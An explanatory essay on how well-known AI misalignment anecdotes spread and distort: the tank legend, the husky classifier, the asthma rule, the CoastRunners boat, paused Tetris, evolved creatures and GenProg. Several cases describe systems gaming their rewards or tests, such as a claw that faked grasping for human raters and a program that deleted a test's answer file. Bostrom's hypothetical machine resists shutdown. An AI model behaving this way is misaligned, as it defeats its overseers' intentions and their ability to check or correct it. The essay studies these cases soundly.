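# How a few well-known stories shaped public and policymaker views of AI misalignment

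## What misalignment is, and what counts as a standard anecdote

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines might one day take control, and researchers began to use the phrase "AI alignment" around 2016. Most people outside the field know the subject through a handful of stories: a boat in a video game circles for points instead of finishing the race, a hiring tool marks down women, and a chatbot blackmails an engineer. Journalists repeat these stories, lecturers teach with them, and officials cite them.

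Any such story raises the separate questions of whether the event happened, whether the retelling matches the record, and whether hearing the story changes what people believe about AI. People can hear a garbled version of a true story, be persuaded by a false one, or hear an accurate one without changing their minds.

### The basic terms

An invented example can illustrate the vocabulary. A school district wants its children to read better, so it buys a reading tutor, a program that gives them books and listens to them read aloud.

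An AI reading tutor would be misaligned if it worked to keep children at the screen for as long as possible instead of teaching them to read. Beyond that core idea, researchers define alignment in many ways, some of them incompatible, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A common definition requires an AI's goals, values and behaviour to match what its creators or operators intended. Scientists cannot yet tell what coherent goals or values current systems have, if any, so much of the research uses a narrower definition, under which an AI is aligned if it behaves as intended. That definition doesn't specify whose intentions count. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence on AI risks, lists developers, operators, users, specific communities and society as a whole as possibilities, depending on the context.

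A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the goal people care about. The tutor's makers cannot measure reading ability minute by minute, so they count the pages each child turns. Real systems depend on proxies throughout. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) as a proxy for working code.

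Specification gaming means meeting the literal objective while defeating its purpose. The tutor would do this if it gave every child picture books with one word per page, raising the page count without teaching anyone to read. When the objective is a training reward, the score that a learning system adjusts itself to raise, researchers call this reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, compare it to a student copying another's homework to get the right answers. They blame the misspecified task rather than the learning algorithm, which worked as intended. They also expect the problem to grow as algorithms improve, because stronger algorithms can find intricate loopholes that weaker ones would miss.

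Reward hacking has proved harder to define formally. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, observes that people tend to know it when they see it. Optimising a measure unrelated to the goal hardly qualifies, and neither does falling slightly short of perfection. Laidlaw therefore starts from a reference policy, an ordinary way of behaving that the designers had in mind, and sets two conditions for reward hacking. Under the reference policy, the proxy and the true goal must rise and fall together. When the system optimises the proxy alone, it must then do worse on the true goal than the reference policy did. In ordinary lessons, children who turn more pages do learn more, so page-turning is a reasonable proxy. The tutor hacks its reward only if its pupils end up reading worse than children in those lessons.

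Algorithmic bias means that a computer system gives systematically worse results for one group of people than for another. The tutor would be biased in this way if its speech recogniser marked correct reading as wrong more often for children with a regional accent. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophy paper on the concept, describes a continuing controversy over what part algorithms themselves play in such results, and separates the question of where a bias is located from that of who is responsible for it.

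Dataset bias is a flaw in training data that lets a system score well by learning the wrong cue. Suppose the tutor's makers also train it to spot dyslexia from handwriting, and every sample from a dyslexic child comes from one clinic that uses lined paper. The tutor may learn to detect lined paper instead of dyslexia. Despite the shared word "bias", a system can have dataset bias without algorithmic bias, since a tutor that looks for lined paper may fail all children equally.

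Dataset bias and specification gaming also overlap. One model that was supposed to detect pneumonia learned to recognise scans from hospitals with more pneumonia cases, and Rogero counts this as reward hacking. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead separates failures of specification, where people asked for the wrong thing, from failures of generalisation, where they asked for the right thing and the system learned something else. It does so because the technical solutions differ. The makers of the tutor would fix the picture-book problem by rewriting the objective, and the lined-paper problem by collecting handwriting from more clinics.

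### How bias and specification gaming are related

Both can come from optimising a proxy. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) traces how this happens in predictive policing, the use of software to decide where to send officers. The stated aim is to reduce crime. Nobody can observe future crime, so the software learns from past arrests, which measure police activity better than they measure crime. Districts that were heavily policed have more recorded arrests, so the software sends more officers there. Those officers make more arrests, which are added to the data. Using arrests as a proxy has produced a bias against the people who live in those districts, and the feedback loop sustains it.

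Specification gaming and bias usually harm different people. Specification gaming first harms whoever set the objective, as when the district paid for reading lessons and got page-turning instead. Bias can leave the buyer satisfied. If the tutor works for most children, average scores rise and the district renews the contract, while the children with the accent fall behind. LaCroix makes the general point that a model can be well aligned relative to one party and misaligned relative to another.

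The remedies differ too. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish harms from incompetence, where a system is not good enough at its task, from harms from misdirected competence, where it is good at the wrong task. A better speech recogniser would help the children with the accent, but a better optimiser would find more one-word picture books. The division is imperfect, since Jha and colleagues allow that social harms can arise from either source, and better predictions would not repair the arrest data. Many AI ethics researchers therefore look beyond the model. According to Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, these researchers trace bias to social systems that encode historical inequities, and call for institutional governance, regulation and a say in design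 for the people affected.

Failures also differ in how purposeful they look. An AI tutor that seeks out one-word books seems to be cheating, while one that mishears an accent seems to be malfunctioning. This impression is a poor guide to what is happening inside the system. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) points out that optimising an incomplete criterion can be enough to cause failure, without deliberate deception. Experts disagree about when to speak of an AI's goals. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgements of 272 experts, one comment attributes harm to "human values imprinted into the model" and denies that the AI has goals of its own. Another holds that a subtask an AI sets itself on the way to a human goal is still an AI goal, and can still conflict with a human one.

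### Does bias count as misalignment?

Researchers who say yes argue that a system which fails the people it affects is misaligned with them, whatever its developer thinks of it. LaCroix's policing case adds an argument about mechanism, that arrests are an imperfect measure of crime just as turned pages are an imperfect measure of reading. This usage is common. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviewed 281 papers on the social side of alignment in language technology and identified seven ways of framing the task, one of which was assessing bias and fairness. Its most frequent label for what a paper was trying to align was "underspecified".

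Other researchers reserve the word "misalignment" for systems that optimise for unwanted ends, especially future systems capable enough to escape human control. One reason is that remedies for social harm and for takeover can conflict. Jha and colleagues give the example of stopping chatbots from making things up. This reduces misinformation, which someone concerned with social harm would welcome, but a researcher concerned with takeover may object that it also makes the system more capable, and that a capable system with bad aims is more dangerous. The other reason is concern for the field's reputation. Casper, in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who feared that people annoyed by over-cautious chatbots would come to equate alignment with "making AI systems inoffensive". Casper accepts this concern but rejects the idea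 that work on present risks is separate from work on existential ones.

Even a narrow definition of misalignment can include bias. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, limits misalignment to cases where an AI "knowingly" causes harm against its developer's intent. Yet its first example is a system that rejects too many loan applications from minority groups. This qualifies because the paper counts an AI as knowing any factor that is present in the model or its training.

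The split also shows in who works together. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. The camps are less separate than that figure suggests, because the study sorted papers by keywords and 51% of the authors in the network had keywords from both sides in their work.

Whether a biased system is also misaligned, under the definition at the head of this section, depends on the case. Policing software that tries to maximise arrests is pursuing a different goal from the one its users state, so it is both biased and misaligned. A speech recogniser that is worse at some accents is biased but is not pursuing a different goal. Presenting the second kind of case as evidence about the first confuses two separate problems, and policymakers have reason to notice. Jha and colleagues observe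 that the EU's AI Act refers to alignment with human intent without separating these meanings, although auditing a system for demographic bias requires different methods from auditing its ability to copy itself.

### The test for a standard anecdote

A standard anecdote is a single case that recurs for years in at least two of three settings: journalism, teaching and official documents. Teaching includes textbooks, syllabuses and lecture slides. Official documents include government reports, legislative records and testimony. If a magazine ran the lined-paper story in 2019, a textbook repeated it in 2021 and a parliamentary committee cited it in 2024, it would count as a standard anecdote. A story that was front-page news for a month and never came up again would not count, however many people read it.

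Passing the test does not show that a story is true or influential. An invented case can recur as easily as a real one. Documents can show who told a story, when, in what words and sometimes from which earlier version, but not whether it changed a reader's beliefs. A minister who opens a speech with the lined-paper story may have made up her mind years earlier and asked an aide for an illustration. Frequent retelling may also be a result of public worry rather than its cause. To show influence, researchers need to compare people who heard the story with similar people who did not. The test also misses some stories, because classroom talk and private briefings leave few written records.

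### How likely, and what kind

A story can affect both how likely a person thinks a harm is (perceived likelihood) and what they think the harm and its cause would be (perceived type of risk). The cause could be faulty data, a badly chosen goal, a system with aims of its own, or human misuse. Polls and commentators often merge these two beliefs.

A reader might think that a water company using AI has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious failure in any year, and expect faulty data to be the cause. She then reads that a pump-control program let a reservoir run low.

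If the article blames a broken sensor, she may raise her estimate to 5 in 100 and keep her idea of the cause, so that only the perceived likelihood changes. If the article instead explains that the company had rewarded the program for low electricity bills, she may decide that one incident is no reason to change her estimate of 1 in 100, but now expect the next failure to come from a badly chosen goal. In that case only the perceived type changes. A pollster who asked how worried she was might detect the first change but would probably miss the second, although the second could alter which policies she supports, for example from better sensors to checks on what the program is rewarded for.

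The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar separation when it calls the "likelihood, nature, and timing" of loss of human control over AI unusually ambiguous. Some experts think such an event implausible, and others think it likely enough to deserve attention given its severity. There is therefore no agreed figure for judging whether the public's estimate of this risk is too high or too low. The type of risk is easier to judge in individual cases, because investigators can often establish what went wrong. It also directly affects which remedies are suitable. Shah and colleagues sort AI risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks (harms from the interaction of many parties, with no single one at fault) because each group calls for different precautions.

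### How a retelling can go wrong

Every retelling leaves out details. An omission distorts the story if knowing the missing detail would change a listener's idea of what happened, and the only way to tell is to compare the retelling with the record.

Suppose the engineers' own account of the reservoir case is as follows. They built a simulated reservoir, rewarded the program for low electricity bills and watched. The program cut pumping until the simulated reservoir stood at 40% of capacity. A year later an outside engineer showed that an error in the simulation explained part of the fall. This was a staged test, an experiment that puts a model in an invented situation to see what it can or will do. AI developers often report such tests in a system card, the document that sets out a model's tests, limits and risks. Retellings of a case like this can fail in five ways:

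- The event never happened. A columnist describes a town that woke to dry taps, and a search for the source finds no town, no company and no date.
- The setup is missing. "An AI drained a reservoir to 40%" leaves out the simulation and the reward for low bills.
- The teller adds an intention. The program "decided that the town could do without water", when the record shows only that it cut pumping and that lower bills raised its score.
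- The outcome grows. A fall to 40% becomes an empty reservoir, or one test becomes something that "keeps happening".
- A later dispute drops out. Writers go on quoting the 40% years after the outside engineer found the error.

When a retelling adds intention to an AI's behaviour, it can be hard to say who is responsible, because researchers' own terms suggest intention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and states that its definitions assume nothing about consciousness or subjective experience. Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in a sense that includes what they call an "instinctive" bias. A reporter can quote either source word for word and still leave readers imagining a scheming AI that the researchers never described.

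Different distortions may affect different beliefs. Leaving out the setup of a laboratory exercise makes it read like an accident in ordinary use, which could make harm seem more likely. Adding an intention makes a badly chosen goal look like a system with its own aims, which changes the kind of problem readers perceive even if their estimate of its likelihood stays the same.

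## The tank-detection legend and other early tales, 1960s to 2015

One of the oldest standard anecdotes about AI concerns a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many internal weights. In the story, the US Army wants to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. Researchers train a network on 50 pictures of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it then correctly sorts all 100 of the pictures they had kept back for testing. The Pentagon runs its own tests and finds that the network does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

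Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, published this version in 2008. It explains dataset bias well. The 100 extra pictures came from the same photography sessions as the training pictures, so the weather revealed the answer in both, and only pictures from elsewhere could have exposed the fault. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses "shortcut" for a rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data from elsewhere. It lists "tank legend" among the names researchers have given to the problem.

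Nobody has shown that the Army ever had such a network.

### What changes between tellings

Branwen's web page *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* (2011, with many later additions) collects more than twenty versions of the story, which differ in almost every detail. The researchers work for the US Army in most versions and for NATO in others. The story is set in the 1960s, the 1980s or the 1991 Gulf War. The network has to tell tanks from empty woods, American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood copies. It instead learns to detect clouds, shadows, the time of day or a difference in how the film was developed. The tanks are in sunshine in some versions and under cloud in others.

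Versions of the tank story differ most in their endings. In one, the researchers find the mistake within hours. In a 2007 statistics textbook by Gordon Rugg, the network fails in front of visiting officers. In a 2002 lecture at Rice University, the network controlled unmanned tanks, which did nothing on bright days and would "start firing like crazy" on hazy days.

The missing source is better evidence that the tank story is false than the contradictions between its versions, since witnesses to real events also contradict each other. Branwen argues that a persistent searcher can usually trace a garbled true story to some obscure document that is recognisably the original. Here each citation leads to another retelling, and the earliest ones found date from the early 1990s and involve the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI research. A BBC documentary series broadcast a similar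 story in 1991, and Dreyfus printed the tank story twice in 1992.

Kaufman (2015), in *Detecting Tanks*, gives two more reasons to doubt the story. It lets listeners feel cleverer than the experts of the day, which makes it appealing whether or not it is true. Many people would also have worked on such a project, yet none has come forward to say what happened. Kaufman also argued that the event could only have happened a few years before the 1992 article, but withdrew that argument in 2017 after a reader pointed out a 1964 paper on tank recognition.

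### Fredkin's question and Minsky's film

In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote to Yudkowsky that he himself was the source of the story. He recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier on training a network to detect tanks in pictures of a field. He stood up afterwards and said that the picture with tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the one without them from a cloudy day. He suggested that the network had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one, but he did not mention in his email whether anyone had checked.

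Branwen thinks the talk described work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who built an early network to recognise tanks in aerial photographs in 1962 and 1963. If so, Fredkin's objection was probably wrong, because one of the project's processing steps removed absolute brightness from the images, according to a 1962 project report. Kanal later wrote that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Branwen suggests that because of this secrecy, nobody could answer Fredkin in print, and people who repeated his question gradually turned it into a finding. Later tellers had to invent how the researchers discovered their mistake, which would explain why the endings differ so much.

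The reconstruction is plausible but unproved. Fredkin did not name the speakers, he was recalling the talk after half a century, and secrecy could have hidden a failed project. Branwen replies that other Army projects of this kind should by now have left declassified reports or spin-offs, and that searches have found none that fit.

Marvin Minsky, who founded MIT's AI laboratory, gave another account in *Embarrassing mistakes in perceptron research*, a Web of Stories video recorded in 2011. In his telling, a perceptron (an early kind of neural network) perfectly separated pictures of forest with and without camouflaged tanks. A few hours later, its makers realised that they had developed the two rolls of film differently, so one set was slightly darker.

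Minsky had just told a story about a friend in Italy whose perceptron could distinguish Bach chorales from chorales by students. Minsky said he had looked through the scores and noticed that the notes in one bottom corner of the page were enough to tell the two apart, and his friend checked and agreed. The Bach story is first-hand testimony about someone Minsky knew, while the tank story has no named researcher, institution or date, only "one of our research institutions".

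Some people still think something similar happened. One commenter on *Detecting Tanks* had heard the story from a PhD supervisor who seemed to have "some more direct knowledge" of it. A Reddit user remembered Army tests in the 1980s in which a missile's image-recognition system worked in German forests but failed in the desert because it had been detecting trees. Others think some version of the story is probably true because the mistake is so common. They may be right, but even a real case of a network confusing tanks with lighting would not confirm the story's details about the 200 photographs, the Pentagon's tests or the weather.

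### How the story travelled, and what happened to the warnings

People have used the tale to support different conclusions. Dreyfus took it to show that a network must share human common sense before it can generalise as people do. The chemists Goodacre, Neal and Kell, who cited a BBC programme in 1994, concluded that scientists should choose their training data carefully. Yudkowsky used it to argue against teaching goals to a powerful AI by example. In 2017 the *New York Times* reported on a program that its creators said could infer sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Tomaso Poggio of MIT used the tank story to illustrate that such a program might be detecting something else. The tale had become a standard anecdote, repeated in textbooks, lectures and a national newspaper over 25 years.

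Many people who told the tank story warned that it might not be true, but later tellers often dropped the warning. In a 1992 article written with Stuart Dreyfus, Hubert Dreyfus introduced the story as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is an approach to AI based on neural networks). Kaufman noticed that Hubert Dreyfus's book of the same year has almost the same passage without the words "the legend of".

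Fraser (1998) wrote on a web page that the story "might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter", a caveat that also seems to have been lost in retelling. Fraser ended with the joke that the military was "now the proud owner" of an expensive computer that could tell whether it was sunny. A computing textbook by Linda Null and Julie Lobur, first published in 2003, has the same number of photographs, with half of them also kept hidden, and a government that is "now the proud owner" of a weather-detecting network. The textbook probably drew on Fraser or on a common source, but it presents the story as a real military research project, with no caveat.

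In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky calls the story a parable "which might or might not be fact". The forum post *Machine learning and unintended consequences* quotes a nearly identical passage from another of his essays, where the only hint of doubt is the opening, "Once upon a time". Other writers stated their doubts, including the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, who called the tale "perhaps apocryphal" in 2006.

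| Telling | What the network had to tell apart | What it learned | Warning to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, article, 1992 | Woods with and without tanks | Shadows (tanks in sun) | "legend" |
| Dreyfus, book, 1992 | Forest with and without tanks | Shadows (tanks in sun) | None |
| Fraser, 1998 | Trees with and without hidden tanks | Colour of the sky (tanks under cloud) | "might be apocryphal" |
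| Null and Lobur, textbook, 2003 | Landscapes with and without hidden tanks | Colour of the sky (tanks under cloud) | None |
| Hayles, 2006 | Real tanks and plywood copies | Clouds | "perhaps apocryphal" |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Forest with and without camouflaged tanks | Weather (tanks under cloud) | "might or might not be fact" |
| Minsky, for Web of Stories, 2011 | Forest with and without camouflaged tanks | Darkness of the film | None |
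| *New York Times*, 2017 | American and Russian tanks | Brightness (American tanks in sun) | "classic parable" |

Even when a warning that the tank story may be untrue survives, it may do little good. The story appears in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures that, according to McGregor's *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, is meant to collect failures "experienced in the real world". The entry, *Incident 29*, describes the story as "potentially apocryphal", but its data fields list the United States government as the alleged developer, deployer and victim. An automatic classifier has also filed it under "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". A researcher who counted entries by category without reading them would include an event that probably never happened, and would put it under the wrong type of risk.

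### The husky and the asthma rule

Two later cases illustrate much the same lesson and are well documented. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately built a classifier with a hidden flaw to test LIME, their method for showing which parts of an input led a program to its answer. They trained the classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

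They then showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Two answers were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow. At first, ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a cue it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group answered the questions twice without seeing explanations, so some of the change could have come from a second look at the pictures.

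The classifier was part of a test of human trust, and the paper states that the researchers "trained this bad classifier intentionally". A 2017 article by Evgeniy Nikolaychuk nevertheless told the story as an accident, in which a network meant to distinguish dogs from wolves "learned incorrectly". The way people present the case may encourage this. Singh's lecture slides, *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions*, show the classifier's answers with the line "Only 1 mistake!" before revealing the snow. A listener who remembers only the surprise could easily assume that it surprised the researchers too, and mistake the test for careless engineering.

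The asthma case comes from real medical research, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one set of patients they scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

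The project also tested a system whose rules people could read. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The data contained this pattern because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. A program that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent home the patients who most needed that treatment.

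The team decided not to use the neural networks on patients and chose logistic regression instead. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see the relevant weight and change it. They knew ways to remove the asthma problem from the networks, but they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. A later readable model, trained on data from the same research, supported this concern. It rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower risk, perhaps for the same reason.

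Retellings can easily misstate which system produced the asthma rule. The readable system produced it, and the researchers inferred that the neural networks had learned it as well. Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the networks had "certainly" learned it, while Caruana wrote "probably" in lecture slides from 2017. Nobody was harmed, because the researchers found the problem before the planned trial.

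### Should people keep telling the tank story?

Branwen thinks the tank story should not be used as a warning if it is a myth. A mythical example doesn't show how common or serious dataset bias is, and it may make people complacent by portraying neural networks as toys whose failures are obvious and funny. Branwen's main objection is that the story draws attention to dataset bias, which is less dangerous than a wrong objective. A system that learned the wrong cue tends to make visible errors, which can be used as new examples to correct it. A wrong objective does more harm as algorithms improve, as Krakovna and colleagues also expected, and better data will not help.

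Branwen also argues that modern methods make the tank mistake unlikely. Engineers routinely vary the brightness of training images, start from networks trained on huge and varied collections, and inspect maps of the image areas that influence an answer. In a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, a program trained to recognise cars in one image collection was 57% accurate on that collection and 36% accurate on another, a large drop but not a collapse.

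There is good evidence that shortcut learning is more persistent than this suggests. Geirhos and colleagues report that shortcuts remain even in very large datasets. The pneumonia detector that learned to recognise hospitals did so partly from a metal token on one hospital's scans. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes models that judged dementia by image quality, and others that predicted the quality of sheet metal from production speed instead of the forces applied to it.

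The same survey distinguishes misleading patterns created by how people collected the data from those that exist in the world. The tank story is an example of the first kind, and photographing both scenes in all weathers would fix the problem. The asthma pattern exists in the world, so more records from the same hospitals would only confirm it. Branwen's point about errors correcting themselves is less comforting in the asthma case, because the new examples would be deaths among patients the program had sent home.

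Defenders of the story reply that it can teach a true lesson even if it is false. David Gerhard thought it was probably apocryphal but repeated it in a 2003 technical report because it "describes a true difficulty". The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich's experience partly supports them. His team photographed 54 kinds of insect in alcohol, one kind at a time, and trained a classifier that seemed surprisingly good. It was relying on the patterns of bubbles, which differed from day to day. Knowing the story had not prevented the error, and Dietterich was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)".

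Retelling has also distorted the argument over the legend. In a mailing-list post, Mateos (2017) quoted Branwen's advice not to repeat the story, but then said Branwen had concluded that it was "relevant nonetheless".

A false story can explain how a failure works as well as a true one can, so it can help listeners understand the type of risk. But it isn't evidence of how often the failure happens, so it gives them no reason to change how likely they think it is. The asthma case teaches the same mechanism and has a record that readers can check, so it is a better example for teachers and officials to use.

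### Wishes, brooms and paperclips

Stories about badly chosen goals, the problem that worries Branwen more, are much older than computers. King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and then he cannot eat or drink. In Ovid's version, the god who granted the wish lets him wash the power away. In Nathaniel Hawthorne's nineteenth-century retelling, Midas also turns his daughter to gold. In 2014 the computer scientist Stuart Russell compared the myth to the problem of giving a machine an objective, because Midas gets exactly what he asked for instead of what he wanted.

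In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), which many people know from Disney's *Fantasia*, the apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water. His request is reasonable, unlike Midas's wish, but he does not know the spell to stop the broom. When he splits it with an axe, both halves keep fetching water.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals), applied the story of the sorcerer's apprentice to computers in a 1960 article in *Science*. He worried that a machine may act so fast that people can no longer prevent the damage by the time they understand what it is doing. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsold bottles before realising that production should have stopped months earlier. If people cannot interfere with a machine once it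 has started, he warned, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they "really desire". Wiener meant this as practical advice about automation and used the fairy tale only to explain the danger.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment, in 2003 and developed it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In it, someone builds a machine far more intelligent than any human and gives it the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The machine would have reason to prevent people from switching it off, since that would mean fewer paperclips, and to turn the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom used the example to argue that high intelligence does not guarantee sensible goals, and that a system with a harmless-sounding goal may still have reasons to seize resources and resist control. Making paperclips is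 such a trivial goal that the harm clearly comes from the goal itself and not from any hatred of people.

The argument depends on an "if" that a short retelling can easily drop, much as retellings of Fredkin's suggestion dropped its question mark. "A machine with this goal would turn the world into paperclips" then becomes "researchers think AI will turn the world into paperclips". Some listeners may dismiss that prediction as silly and think they have refuted Bostrom's argument, while others may take it as an expert estimate and become more worried. But the example isn't evidence of how likely such a disaster is. A forecast would need evidence that someone will build a machine that powerful, that its goal will have no limit, and that nobody will be able to correct it in time. Bostrom gives other arguments in the book that the danger is real, and they have to be judged without relying on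 the paperclip example.

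## The boat race and the lists of specification gaming, 2016 to 2020

Midas, the enchanted broom and the paperclip machine are fictional. The best-known real example of a badly chosen goal is a boat that went round in circles. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of the AI company OpenAI published a video of it in a short post on 21 December 2016.

### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an experiment with CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The company was using it to test reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, tries out actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Most people would say the aim of CoastRunners is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect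 how well an agent raced, so they included the game in an internal benchmark, a set of tests for comparing systems.

The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored about 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

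The video is good evidence that this happened, but readers cannot tell from it how often it would happen again, because the post does not give the number of training runs, the actual scores or any description of the human players.

Clark and Amodei called the behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a video game, but said more generally that relying on proxies often works well and sometimes leads to unwanted or dangerous actions. They suggested that the agent could imitate human players, have people rate its play, or train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a race is to finish. They warned that these remedies might fail too, because an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as unimportant when the stakes were higher.

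### Why looping beats racing

An example with invented numbers shows why an agent that maximises its score ends up in the lagoon. Suppose each target is worth 40 points and a full race takes 120 seconds. A boat that completes the race hits 25 targets. A boat that heads for the lagoon hits four targets on the way, arrives after 20 seconds, and then takes 10 seconds for each circle.

| Points after 120 seconds | Racing | Looping |
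|---|---|---|
| Targets along the course | 25 × 40 = 1,000 | 4 × 40 = 160 |
| Targets in the lagoon | 0 | 10 circles × 3 × 40 = 1,200 |
| Crossing the finish line | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,360 |

The agent can reach this result without understanding racing. It starts by steering more or less at random, and whenever it hits a target, training makes the actions that led there more likely. At first this may teach it to move along the course, but at some point it happens to turn in the lagoon and hits a target that has just reappeared. Circling earns 12 points a second and racing earns about 8, so training strengthens the circling and then improves its timing. In this example, fires and collisions matter only if they slow the boat down. The score doesn't depend on whether the boat finishes, so training does not correct the behaviour.

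The boat race fits Laidlaw's definition of reward hacking. Ordinary players who get further along the course also tend to hit more targets, but an agent trained only on the score does not finish the course.

A bonus for finishing would help in some conditions. With a 500-point bonus, racing earns 1,500 points, more than looping. But if the game runs for 240 seconds and a boat stops scoring once it finishes, looping earns 2,800 points and the agent goes back to the lagoon. The designer has to compare the bonus with the best loop available, including loops that nobody has found yet.

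### The paused Tetris game and the claw

The programmer Tom Murphy presented an earlier case on 1 April 2013 at SIGBOVIK, a conference for joke papers, though he said the work was "100% real". *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes two programs. The first searched a recording of Murphy playing a Nintendo game for places in the console's memory where the numbers tended to rise, since these might hold the score or the level. The second looked ahead to the results of many sequences of button presses and chose the ones that made those numbers go up.

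The method worked well on the opening levels of *Super Mario Bros.* but very badly on *Tetris*, where players must pack falling blocks into complete lines. The program placed the blocks "worse than random" and completed no lines. Just before the next block would have ended the game, it pressed pause and never resumed. It could pause because Murphy's recording included the start button, which also pauses the game.

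The program that paused Tetris only compared numbers in memory and had no representation of losing, so it did not pause to avoid losing, as people usually say. Murphy suggested, about a different game, that pausing may have looked like modest progress because some numbers, such as the position in the music, kept rising. People also usually leave out how badly the program played, which makes the pause seem cleverer than it was.

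In June 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind, another AI company, reported on a remedy that the boat post had proposed, learning from human judgements. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method in which a person watches pairs of short clips and picks the better one. The system builds a model of what the person wants, and the agent trains to score well on that model. About 900 judgements taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. But a robot meant to grasp objects learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. A person's impression of a video was also a proxy that an agent could exploit. The team fixed this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

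Later writers often cite the accompanying research paper for the claw, but the claw is not in it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports a different failure, in the table-tennis game Pong. When the researchers collected feedback only at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so the rallies went on endlessly. The wrong citation does little harm, because readers can still find the first-hand account of the claw in OpenAI's post, whereas nobody has found one for the tank story.

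### From single cases to lists

Researchers in digital evolution had been telling each other such stories for decades. In this field, a computer makes copies of programs or simulated creatures with random changes, and keeps the ones that do best on a measure called a fitness function. Lehman, Clune and colleagues wrote in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) that most of the stories had spread by word of mouth, often as comic relief during talks. The organisers asked for first-hand accounts on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. The researchers who sent in those 32 became co-authors.

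Several of the stories resemble the boat's. In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve creatures that could walk, and measured their average speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures grew tall and rigid and scored well by falling over. Another team used a program called GenProg to repair a faulty sorting program, and tested whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which the test counted as sorted. In a different experiment, GenProg's candidate programs were supposed to produce output that matched the correct answers stored in a file. One candidate deleted the file, and the test then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others.

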